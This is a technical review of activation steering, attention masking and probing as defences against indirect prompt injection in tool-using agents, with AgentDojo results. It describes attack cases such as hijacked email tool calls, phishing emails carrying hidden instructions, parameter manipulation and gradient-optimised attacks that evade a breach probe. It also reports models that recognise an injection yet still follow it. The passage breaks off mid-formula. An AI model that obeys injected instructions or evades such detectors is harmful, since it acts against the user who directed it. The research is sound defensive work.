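# Activation steering and selective masking as inference-time defences against prompt injection

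## What do these defences protect against, and what do they change inside the model?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in content that the model will retrieve later, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, without typing anything into the application. The model may then follow those instructions as if they came from the user. Activation steering and selective masking are defences that work inside the model while it runs. Steering shifts the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Masking reduces or removes the influence of chosen parts of the input on the rest of the computation. Neither defence changes the model's weights, which are the parameters set during training.

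*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) includes an example from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. A user asks an agent (a language model that can call tools) to summarise some emails. The agent calls its email-reading tool, which returns the messages, including one with an instruction to send an email elsewhere. Without a defence, the model makes the tool call the attacker wanted. With Russinovich's steering defence, it writes the summary and doesn't send the attacker's email.

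*Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) described the attack early on. It pointed out that anyone can prompt a model by planting text where the application is likely to look, whereas people had usually assumed that the prompts came from the user. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google compared successive versions of a public web archive and found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign similar to the example above. The emails contained a lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections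 Inside Phishing Emails*.

Russinovich's threat model assumes that the attacker controls only the content that tools return, and cannot change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message or the tool definitions. The attacker may try to make the agent call a tool of their choosing, as in the email example, or may change a value inside a legitimate call, such as the account number in a payment the user requested. This second attack is called parameter manipulation. Russinovich leaves out delegated authority, where the user has told the agent to do whatever a document says, because following the document is then arguably correct. CounterSteer also does not edit text that a user pastes from a poisoned page into their own message.

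### Why data can pass for instructions

A language model processes text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system prompt, the request for a summary and the text of every email follow one another in that sequence. Special tokens called role tags mark where the user's message ends and the tool's output begins, and training teaches the model to treat the tool's output as information. But the emails go through the same computation as the request, with no separate channel.

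Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models do not reliably use the tags to identify who wrote a passage. In their experiments, the model's internal representation of who wrote a passage followed its style more than its tag, so a command phrased like a user's was represented as user text even inside a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where their measure of this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The account may not fit every model. Russinovich found the same link between confusion and successful attacks in one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, but not in another, Qwen3-30B.

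### How the model gets from tokens to a reply

The model turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. Leaving normalisation aside, for the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$:

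$$\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta\mathbf{h}_{t,\text{attn}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta\mathbf{h}_{t,\text{mlp}}^{(\ell)}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. The activations in this report mostly come from the residual stream.

Attention is the only place where one token's content can reach another's. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies every token's residual stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. To update the token at position $T$, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including $T$, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

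$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_T \cdot \mathbf{k}_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\mathbf{q}_T \cdot \mathbf{k}_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathbf{o} = \sum_t \alpha_t \mathbf{v}_t$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value is what the token contributes, scaled by that weight. The weights sum to one.

The model first processes its whole input, a stage called prefill, and stores the keys and values of every position in the KV cache. It then generates one token at a time. Each new token has its own query and attends to the cached keys and values, so the model does not have to process all the emails again for every word of the summary. In an agent the two stages alternate. The model generates a tool call, the tool's result joins the sequence, and the model prefills that result before it generates again.

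### Where a steering vector acts, and where a mask acts

In the email example, CounterSteer acts while the model prefills the tool result. At three layers of gpt-oss-20b, it subtracts a fixed vector from the residual stream of every token in the result, including those in harmless emails. Later layers compute their keys and values from the altered stream and cache them. When the model writes the summary, the new tokens attend to these altered entries, but CounterSteer does not edit the new tokens. Russinovich's working hypothesis is that one direction in the residual stream carries the signal to treat a passage as an instruction, and that a defence can suppress this signal without losing what the emails are about.

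Steering can also act during generation. In its initial experiments on models that accept images, video and audio as well as text, *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a vector to the activation at each token the model generates. This changes how the model writes its reply but leaves the cached record of the email unchanged.

A mask can lower the attention weight that later tokens give to the injected sentence, to zero if necessary. Because the weights sum to one, the remaining tokens then receive more weight. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its weight on the user's request, 0.3 on the injected sentence and 0.2 on everything else. Fully masking the injected sentence changes these weights to roughly 0.71, 0 and 0.29. A defender can also leave the weights as they are and shrink the injected sentence's cached values instead. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee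 and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for conflicts between instructions of different priority. If the injected sentence's values shrink to zero, the other two parts still contribute with weights of 0.5 and 0.2.

Masking the entire tool result would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the model from summarising these emails, as the user wants. A masking defence therefore has to locate the instruction within the data, or weaken the data only partly. A steering vector that covers the whole result doesn't need to locate the instruction, but it still has to leave enough of the content intact for the model to summarise it.

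Activation steering was in use before it was applied to prompt injection. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) credit the idea to Subramani and colleagues (2022). They build on the method of Turner and colleagues (2023), which takes the difference between a model's activations on contrasting inputs and adds it to the model's activations in later runs. Researchers had already used steering to change models' honesty, sentiment, refusal and sycophancy when Stolfo and colleagues used it to make models keep to a requested format.

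### Why steering towards refusal does not help

Lu and colleagues argue against borrowing a direction from that earlier safety work, where steering makes a model decline a request or recognise it as harmful. Injected instructions are often harmless in themselves, such as an instruction to insert an advertisement, so they give such a direction little harm to detect. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a travel scenario in which the user asks for a reservation at the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and the attacker asks for one at the most expensive hotel in Paris. An agent should carry out either request if it comes from the user, so the Paris booking is wrong because the attacker asked for it.

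Refusal would also be a poor result where it worked. A user who asked for a summary of their emails would get a refusal instead, and any stranger could cause this by sending them a message. Lu and colleagues therefore look for a direction that separates following the injected instruction from following the user's, and steer the model towards following the user's.

### What a defender needs

These methods edit the residual stream, the attention computation or the KV cache, so only someone who controls the software running the model can apply them. They are available to anyone running an open-weight model and to companies serving their own models, but not to customers who reach a model through another company's API.

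Many of the methods also need the positions where the untrusted, retrieved content begins and ends. Russinovich notes that the software serving an agent already tracks where tool results sit in the input. CounterSteer needs no finer location information, such as which tokens in a tool result belong to an injection. An edit applied only to generated tokens can work without these positions.

The alternatives to steering and masking have different drawbacks. Prompt wording can mark the retrieved text as data or repeat the user's request after it, but this uses extra tokens and works only until an attacker finds a phrasing that gets around it. Input filters use a separate classifier to detect and remove injected text, and they give no protection against injections the classifier misses. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give less weight to instructions in data, but it requires a training run for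 each model and changes the model's weights. Controls outside the model restrict what the agent may do with untrusted content, for example by checking where a payment's account number came from, but they require the developer to rebuild part of the application.

### How researchers measure success

Most of the tests on agents in this field use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; a Slack team; a travel agency; and a bank. The agent works in them through 74 tools that read and change the simulated data. A user task is a request such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a security code. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and it pairs every user task with every injection task from the same environment:

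| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The injected text goes in places that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent will look at during its task, such as the body of an email. In the standard attack, the text contains an instruction to carry out the attacker's task before the original one. After each run, fixed functions compare the state of the environment before and after to check, for example, whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that diverts the agent might also divert the judge.

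Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Attack success rate alone is an inadequate measure of a defence, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero but also has no benign utility. In Russinovich's comparison of defences on gpt-oss-20b, a mechanical tool filter allowed no successful attacks in 176 cases, compared with 43% without it, but the agent then completed only 10.9% of the ordinary tasks it could do undefended. Russinovich therefore rejects any steering strength that lowers the attack rate by making the model stop acting.

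Weak models can also appear more secure than they are, even without a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues observed that a model with low utility often fails at the attacker's task even after the injection has diverted it. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of Russinovich's five models, solved at most 15 of 56 ordinary tasks. Without a defence, it carried out the attacker's goal in 10% of cases, compared with nearly half for gpt-oss-20b.

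Figures from different papers do not always use the same test pairs or baseline. Russinovich ran a fixed selection of 180 of the 629 pairs and reports benign utility as a percentage of the undefended model's, so "100%" means no loss of utility, not that the agent solved every task. The benchmark has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs.

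## Can a model's activations show which instruction it is following?

Steering a model back to the user's request can only work if its activations differ between following the user and following an attacker. Researchers look for such differences with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations. Most are linear. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a vector of learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$:

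$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Researchers fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on labelled examples, so the labels determine what the probe detects. If an email tells the assistant to forward a security code, the label could record whether the email contains an injected instruction, whether the model goes on to forward the code, or which task the model is working on at that moment. These labels measure different things. Every failed attack contains an injection that the model never carries out. A model that forwards the code may still write the summary afterwards, as AgentDojo's standard attack tells it to, so forwarding the code doesn't show which task the model is working on at a given moment.

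Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Activations before and after the external text

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker that compares two readings from the same model. In the email example it would work as follows:

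1. TaskTracker puts the user's request into a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model processes this input without generating anything, and TaskTracker records the last token's activation at a chosen layer.
2. It adds the retrieved emails to the request, puts both into the same template, and records the last token's activation again.
3. It subtracts the request-only activation from the activation that includes the emails.
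4. A linear probe classifies the difference as clean or poisoned.

The difference, which Abdelnabi and colleagues call an activation delta, is

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(\text{request} + \text{emails}) - \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(\text{request})$$

The last token can attend to everything before it, so its activation can reflect the whole input. The subtraction gives the probe a reference point for each request, which it needs because users can ask for anything.

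The dataset has more than 500,000 examples. Most of the text comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of questions and paragraphs. The poisoned examples have a second task inserted at the start, middle or end of the paragraph. The injected tasks used for training were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test set had coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training), none of which appeared in training. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.994 and 0.999 at the best layer reported for each, compared with 0.62 to 0.83 at the earliest layer.

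A probe could reach such scores by detecting extra length or an abrupt change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore added longer documents to the test set and tried injected questions about the same paragraph as the user's question. In a harder test on Phi-3 3.8B, they also put the same questions into the clean text, phrased as ordinary prose that the passage then answers. The AUROC fell to about 0.6 in the early layers but stayed at 0.989 or above from layer 15 onwards, so the deeper layers distinguish a question put to the model from one that only appears in the text. On a private test set with long documents, several languages and synthetic emails, the AUROC was 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

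TaskTracker's labels mark whether an injected instruction is present, and its readings mostly track the same thing. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network that turns the change in activations into a distance, and the distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task. However, when they asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise chat logs full of instructions, adding a strongly worded warning to ignore those instructions cut the average distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the level of clean text. The logs hadn't changed, so the distance depends partly on how the model is told to treat them. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the activations capture.

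### Exposure inside a running agent

TaskTracker's examples are single requests with one block of text, whereas an agent makes several tool calls and the injection may arrive late or not at all. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes for this setting on eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the end of the marker that opens each of the model's turns. They labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whatever the model did next. They call this condition exposure.

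The runs came from AgentDojo's four environments, with four system prompts and six ways of phrasing the attack. Dong and colleagues trained on eight combinations from the Slack and workspace environments. In the strictest test, which used 16 combinations where the environment, phrasing and system prompt were all new, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer by its score on that same test. But the signal does not seem to depend on the choice of a single layer, since it usually spans several neighbouring ones, and random directions averaged only 0.46 to 0.59. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on examples from two other agent benchmarks.

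Dong and colleagues retrained the probes for Qwen3-8B with different labels. Probes for exposure scored 0.959 to 0.976 across the held-out sets, while probes for whether the attack eventually succeeded scored 0.825 to 0.891. Timing may explain part of the difference, because an attack can succeed or fail several tool calls after the probed turn.

The model often fails to act on what the probe detects. Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had flagged it, and had GPT-5.4 classify the model's written reasoning and its next action:

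| Reasoning and action | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The reasoning does not mention the risk | 30.9% |
| The reasoning mentions the risk, but the model does not defend against it | 47.0% |
| The reasoning identifies the risk and the action is safe | 22.1% |

Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap and trace it to post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B without post-training already gave AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, so the exposure signal was present before the models were trained to act as agents. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) give post-training a larger role, arguing that instruction tuning concentrates instructions in a compact region of activation space. In their plot of Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned version separates instructions from other text more clearly than the base version.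 The two findings are compatible because a linear probe can use a separation that isn't visible in a two-dimensional plot.

### Using the probe to trigger a warning

Dong and colleagues' defence, Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI), tries to close this gap with text. Before each turn, the exposure probe scores the prefill activations. If the score exceeds 0.5, AGRI inserts a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the model's reasoning. The passage stays in use for the next three turns. AGRI isn't a steering method, because it doesn't edit activations, but it shows how a probe can serve as a gate, a detector that triggers an intervention.

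Dong and colleagues tested it on eight of the hardest attack combinations from the banking and travel environments and measured benign utility in all four environments. The table compares it with two simpler options: appending a safety reminder to every tool result, and inserting the AGRI passage at every turn without a probe.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With tool reminder | With AGRI | Benign utility, no defence | Passage at every turn | With AGRI |
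|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The passage accounts for most of the reduction in attack success, because inserting it at every turn, without relying on the probe, works about as well. The probe raises benign utility by 0.7 to 20.8 percentage points over constant insertion. On the two largest models, the plain reminder stops practically every attack without a probe. The attacker in these tests also wasn't trying to fool the probe. Dong and colleagues did test the exposure probe against attacks that a language model had rewritten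 until they succeeded, and it still scored above 0.99, but they note that none of their attacks optimised directly against the probe or AGRI.

### Which injections would succeed?

A defence that blocks every input containing an injection also blocks inputs whose injections the model would have ignored. In the email example, the user then loses a summary the model would have written correctly. To avoid this, *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one probe to detect an injection and another to predict a breach, the paper's term for an injection that succeeds.

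BASIS reads attention weights instead of the residual stream. For each attention head, it takes the last input token and adds up the weight that this token gives to the developer's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and the weight it gives to the untrusted data, $S_{\text{data}}$. The probes use the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A head that puts 0.5 of its weight on the instructions and 0.3 on the data has a ratio of about 0.63. Collecting the ratios from all heads gives one vector per input, and both probes read that vector.

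Qin and colleagues trained the presence probe on clean and attacked inputs. They trained the breach probe on attacked inputs only, labelling each one by whether the model's answer followed the injection. At inference time, BASIS runs both probes on the prefill and rejects an input only if both scores pass their thresholds.

Across six models and four text tasks, including translation and summarisation, the presence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. But among attacked inputs, it predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. The two probes use largely different heads. On Qwen3-8B, about ten heads per task are enough to detect an injection, while the breach probe typically uses 100 to 300. Using the right labels matters much more than using two probes, since a single probe trained to predict breaches on clean and attacked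 inputs together reached 0.949.

The combined rule avoids many needless rejections when the model already resists most attacks. With the plainest prompt on sentiment classification, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections. The presence probe alone would have rejected all 322 of these inputs. The combined rule rejected only 12.4% of them, but it let through successful attacks in 1.6% of the 500 cases. Translation was harder, and BASIS still rejected 30.7% of the translation inputs that were safe to answer, averaged over the six models.

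The breach probe is also more vulnerable to attack. Qin and colleagues gave an attacker access to the probe scores and used gradients to search for text that would hijack Qwen3-8B and lower the breach score. With BASIS running, 24% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0.6% of ordinary ones. The search produced only 50 examples for one task and one prompt, so the exact rate is uncertain.

### How much accuracy survives on other data?

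Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, put five ways of reading a model's internal state through one common test on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted each method to the test:

- PIShield is a linear probe on the last prompt token, trained to separate clean from injected inputs.
- J-lens translates activations into words the model might be about to produce. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on signs of attack-related words.
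- Attention Tracker measures how far attention has moved from the user's task to the untrusted text.
- The role probe measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message inside the model, following Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion.
- The exposure probe follows the method of Dong and colleagues.

All 2,000 attacks on each model and all 1,000 harmless inputs in the test have the same system message and the same fields for the task and the external content, so a detector can't score well by recognising a template. Gupta and Tembey split the attacks by outcome, using a language model to judge whether the response followed the injection. The table gives AUROCs against the same harmless inputs.

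| Method | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
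| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The exposure probe's 0.836 and 0.683 are well below the 0.934 to 0.979 that Dong and colleagues reported. The drop shows that a probe trained on one prompt format can lose much of its accuracy on another. Attention Tracker is another example of accuracy not carrying over, since it scored a perfect 1.000 on all six models in Qin and colleagues' tests. The probe's drop does not measure how much of its original accuracy came from shortcuts, because more than the template changed. Gupta and Tembey trained their version on AgentDojo runs and then applied it, on different models, to single prompts that have no tool result and put the untrusted text inside the user's message.

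PIShield and J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, which are the attacks defenders most need to catch. On Gemma, J-lens was close to guessing on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest the gap arises because blatant injections are easy both for a detector to spot and for the model to reject.

The other three methods did better on attacks that succeeded, perhaps because they measure how much the untrusted text is shaping the response. Gupta and Tembey did not control for the attacks' length, wording, source or type, and they say that any of these could contribute. Wording is a particular concern on Gemma. To get enough successful attacks, they replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions that end in an added directive. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The exposure probe's advantage on successful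 attacks is about four times as large on Gemma as on Qwen, so the added wording may explain some of it. The wording is unlikely to explain Attention Tracker's advantage, which is about the same on both models.

Gupta and Tembey also cite a case study by Li, Fan and Zhuang in which length, position or visual appearance could account for a probe's near-perfect score. Dong and colleagues tested for a similar problem by varying how much data they used to train a probe for Qwen3-8B. With few examples, the probe scored much better on its training data than on new environments, as one would expect if it were learning shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the training set grew.

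### Reading the task and changing it

The work closest to this question is *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, which looks for a representation of the task the model is executing. In an overwrite attack, the injected instruction displaces the original one. The study uses a benchmark augmented with payloads, which are the instructions an attacker wants carried out, as opposed to the wording that introduces them. It trains a linear probe at each layer and finds a signal that separates executing the original task from executing the injected one. The signal carries over to other models, injection templates and payloads, and to established benchmarks including StruQ and parts of IH-Bench.

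The study then uses this finding to build a steering vector, which moves activations along a single line. Steering makes the model follow the original instruction more often and significantly reduces successful overwrites, without harming its general ability to follow instructions.

A probe's accuracy shows only that activations and labels vary together, and the model may not use that pattern. If steering activations along a direction changes which instruction the model follows, however, that direction affects behaviour. This still doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction to choose between instructions, since a large enough push in any of many directions could disrupt an attack.

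Probes with identical labels can also pick up different things in different models. Dong and colleagues examined this by placing a two-option question about a statement, such as whether there is a risk of prompt injection, at the start of the model's reasoning. They compared the probability the model gave to each option with the exposure probe's scores. Across eight models, the general statement about injection risk ranked between 3rd and 87th of 128 statements in how well it matched the probe. The best match on Qwen3-8B was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, while on Kimi-K3 it was the one about the risk of following embedded instructions instead of the user's task.

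If a probe stays accurate in new environments and prompt formats, the information it detects is available before the model acts, which is enough to trigger a warning or another defence. The probe alone doesn't show that the model uses this information, and an exposure or breach score doesn't identify the task the model is carrying out. A probe is also poor evidence that steering has worked if the defender steers along the probe's own direction, because adding $\alpha\mathbf{w}$ to the activation raises the probe's score before the logistic function by exactly $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$, whatever the model then does. To find out whether the model has gone back to the user's task, a researcher needs a measurement that the intervention doesn't automatically change, along with a check of what the model did.

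## How does a fixed steering vector suppress injected instructions?

The vector that CounterSteer subtracts from tool results differs from model to model. To find it, Russinovich runs the model on attacks that it sometimes follows and sometimes resists, and takes the difference between its average activations in the two cases. He then screens the resulting directions for reliability, checks that shifting activations along them changes the model's behaviour, and deploys the best one that passes both tests.

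### Averaging over many examples

Turner and colleagues' method needs only one pair of prompts, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). But the vector also includes accidental differences between the two prompts, such as length and topic.

A difference in means uses many examples. Let $F$ be the set of episodes in which the model follows the injected instruction and $R$ the set in which it resists. The steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two average activations:

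$$\mathbf{v}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Averaging tends to cancel accidental differences but not systematic ones. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built their vectors from multiple-choice questions and randomised which letter marked the desired answer. Otherwise the vector might have encoded a preference for one letter.

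### What the episodes must hold constant

Prompt injection has more of these systematic differences. Russinovich starts from a set of samples, each with a user's task and a tool result, and embeds an instruction in the tool result in many wordings. These differ in voice and in authority, from no claim of authority to an explicit statement that the instruction replaces earlier ones. The episodes also vary in what the instruction asks for and in whether the surrounding context tells the agent to obey it. For gpt-oss-20b, 24 samples in 24 wordings gave 576 episodes. Russinovich labels each episode as followed or resisted according to the model's own behaviour, and averages the activations over the tokens of the injected instruction.

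If the model follows instructions hidden in invoices more often than instructions hidden in holiday plans, the difference in means will partly separate invoices from holiday plans, and subtracting it could make the model worse at identifying what an email is about. Similarly, if the model follows injected requests to change an account number more often than requests to send an unwanted email, the vector will partly encode which action was requested.

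Russinovich removes these differences by centring. He puts episodes with the same sample, the same requested action and the same delegation setting into one group $g$, and subtracts the group's average from each member before he compares followed with resisted episodes:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i = \mathbf{h}_i - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{g(i)}$$

Only contrasts within a group can now contribute to the direction. A group in which the model follows every instruction adds nothing to it.

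Russinovich centred the GLM-4.5-Air vector on the requested action, but not the vectors for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The paper describes the Llama-3.1-8B vector as both centred and uncentred. To see how much this matters, he compared the vectors with the axis that separates tool hijacking from parameter manipulation. The cosine, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, averaged at most 0.31 in magnitude. The vectors therefore retain some information about the type of attack, but it doesn't dominate them.

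A model that obeys a document because the user asked it to is behaving differently from one that mistakes an email for an order, so delegated authority needs a control. Russinovich found that the activation pattern he steers against was weak or absent when the user had delegated authority to a document. He reports that the direction did not generalise at all until he included delegation as a factor in the contrasts. In a further control, the context mentioned the instructions or denied them authority. The results indicated that the pattern depends on whether authority is actually granted, and that mentioning the instructions is not enough.

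Models also differ in which injection wordings they follow. gpt-oss-20b follows injections more often as they claim more authority. GLM-4.5-Air followed 57.6% of firmly worded injections but only 38.2% of those that explicitly claimed to override earlier instructions. A set of episodes that divides one model's behaviour well may therefore not do so for another, so Russinovich collects new episodes for each model.

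### Why not steer with a probe's weights?

The weight vector of a linear probe trained on the same episodes could also serve as the steering direction. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that other researchers have steered truthfulness and sycophancy with probe weights. Russinovich prefers the difference in means because it is the direction in which the data move, whereas probe training selects the weights that best separate the two groups.

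The two directions come apart when activations vary a lot within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare the mean difference $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ with the Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for separating two groups:

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-group covariance, which measures how widely the members of each group spread in each direction. Suppose the averages of followed and resisted episodes differ by 2 on each of two uncorrelated axes, and the variance within each group is 4 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The mean difference is $(2, 2)$, but the discriminant is proportional to $(0.5, 2)$. It gives the second axis more weight because activations within each group vary less on that axis. This makes the discriminant a better detector than the mean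 difference, although the average activation changes equally on both axes when the model goes from resisting to following.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two on three models, using truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. For a fair comparison, they scaled each direction to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions did. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this gain shrank or vanished when they fitted and tested the vectors on matched texts.

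*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for steering with the mean difference. It assumes that the model reads a concept from its activations with a linear function $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is unknown. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{u}$ to the activation changes the reading by $\alpha\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the mean difference, this change has the right sign for every $\mathbf{w}$ that puts the two averages in the right order. For any other direction, some $\mathbf{w}$ that meets this condition would give no change or a change with the wrong sign. The guarantee is for the worst case, so a defender who knew more about the model might find a better vector. The theorem also does not cover concepts that the model does not read linearly.

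*Steering Role Confusion* (Zhang, Lee and Park, 2026) tests steering on prompt injection itself. Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the same command inside a web page, labelled either as user text or as tool text, and took the difference in mean activations over the command's tokens. Steering with this vector raised or lowered attack success depending on its sign. An earlier replication by Owain Mogford found no significant effect, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to its use of probe directions. But the replication also differed in what it steered, which was the writing style of the model's own reasoning, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of using probe directions.

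### How a candidate direction qualifies

Centring cannot remove the effect of framing. Russinovich changes the wording of an injection to make the model follow or resist it, so the followed group contains more wordings that the model treats as authoritative. The difference in means could therefore encode only an authoritative tone.

The screening step checks whether the direction detects more than an injection's level of authority. Russinovich fits the direction without the firmly worded injections, then measures how well it separates followed from resisted episodes among those injections alone. Because they are all firmly worded, a direction that detected only the level of authority would do no better than chance. His reference value for this test is an AUROC of 0.65. He also fits the direction on separate portions of the data and compares the results, with a reference cosine similarity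 of 0.70.

These scores only rank the candidates. To pass the causal test that follows, a direction must make the model follow fewer injections when subtracted from the injected tokens and more when added. Both effects must occur at a strength low enough that the model can still act. One candidate separated attacks cleanly but changed nothing when Russinovich steered along it. Four of the five deployed vectors passed both parts of the test. Russinovich couldn't test for an increase on Gemma-4-31B because it already followed every injection in the test.

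Russinovich then refits the surviving direction on the full set of samples. His current rule is to exclude one level of authority from this final fit as well, but only the Llama-3.1-8B vector was originally made that way. A new gpt-oss-20b vector fitted this way performed about as well as the deployed one. For the other three models, he withheld the firm wordings only during screening.

### The edit

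At each steered layer $\ell$, CounterSteer replaces the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of every tool-result token with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert \cdot \frac{\mathbf{h} - \alpha_\ell\,\sigma_\ell\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_\ell}{\lVert\mathbf{h} - \alpha_\ell\,\sigma_\ell\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_\ell\rVert}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_\ell$ is the fitted direction, scaled to length 1. It points from resisting towards following.
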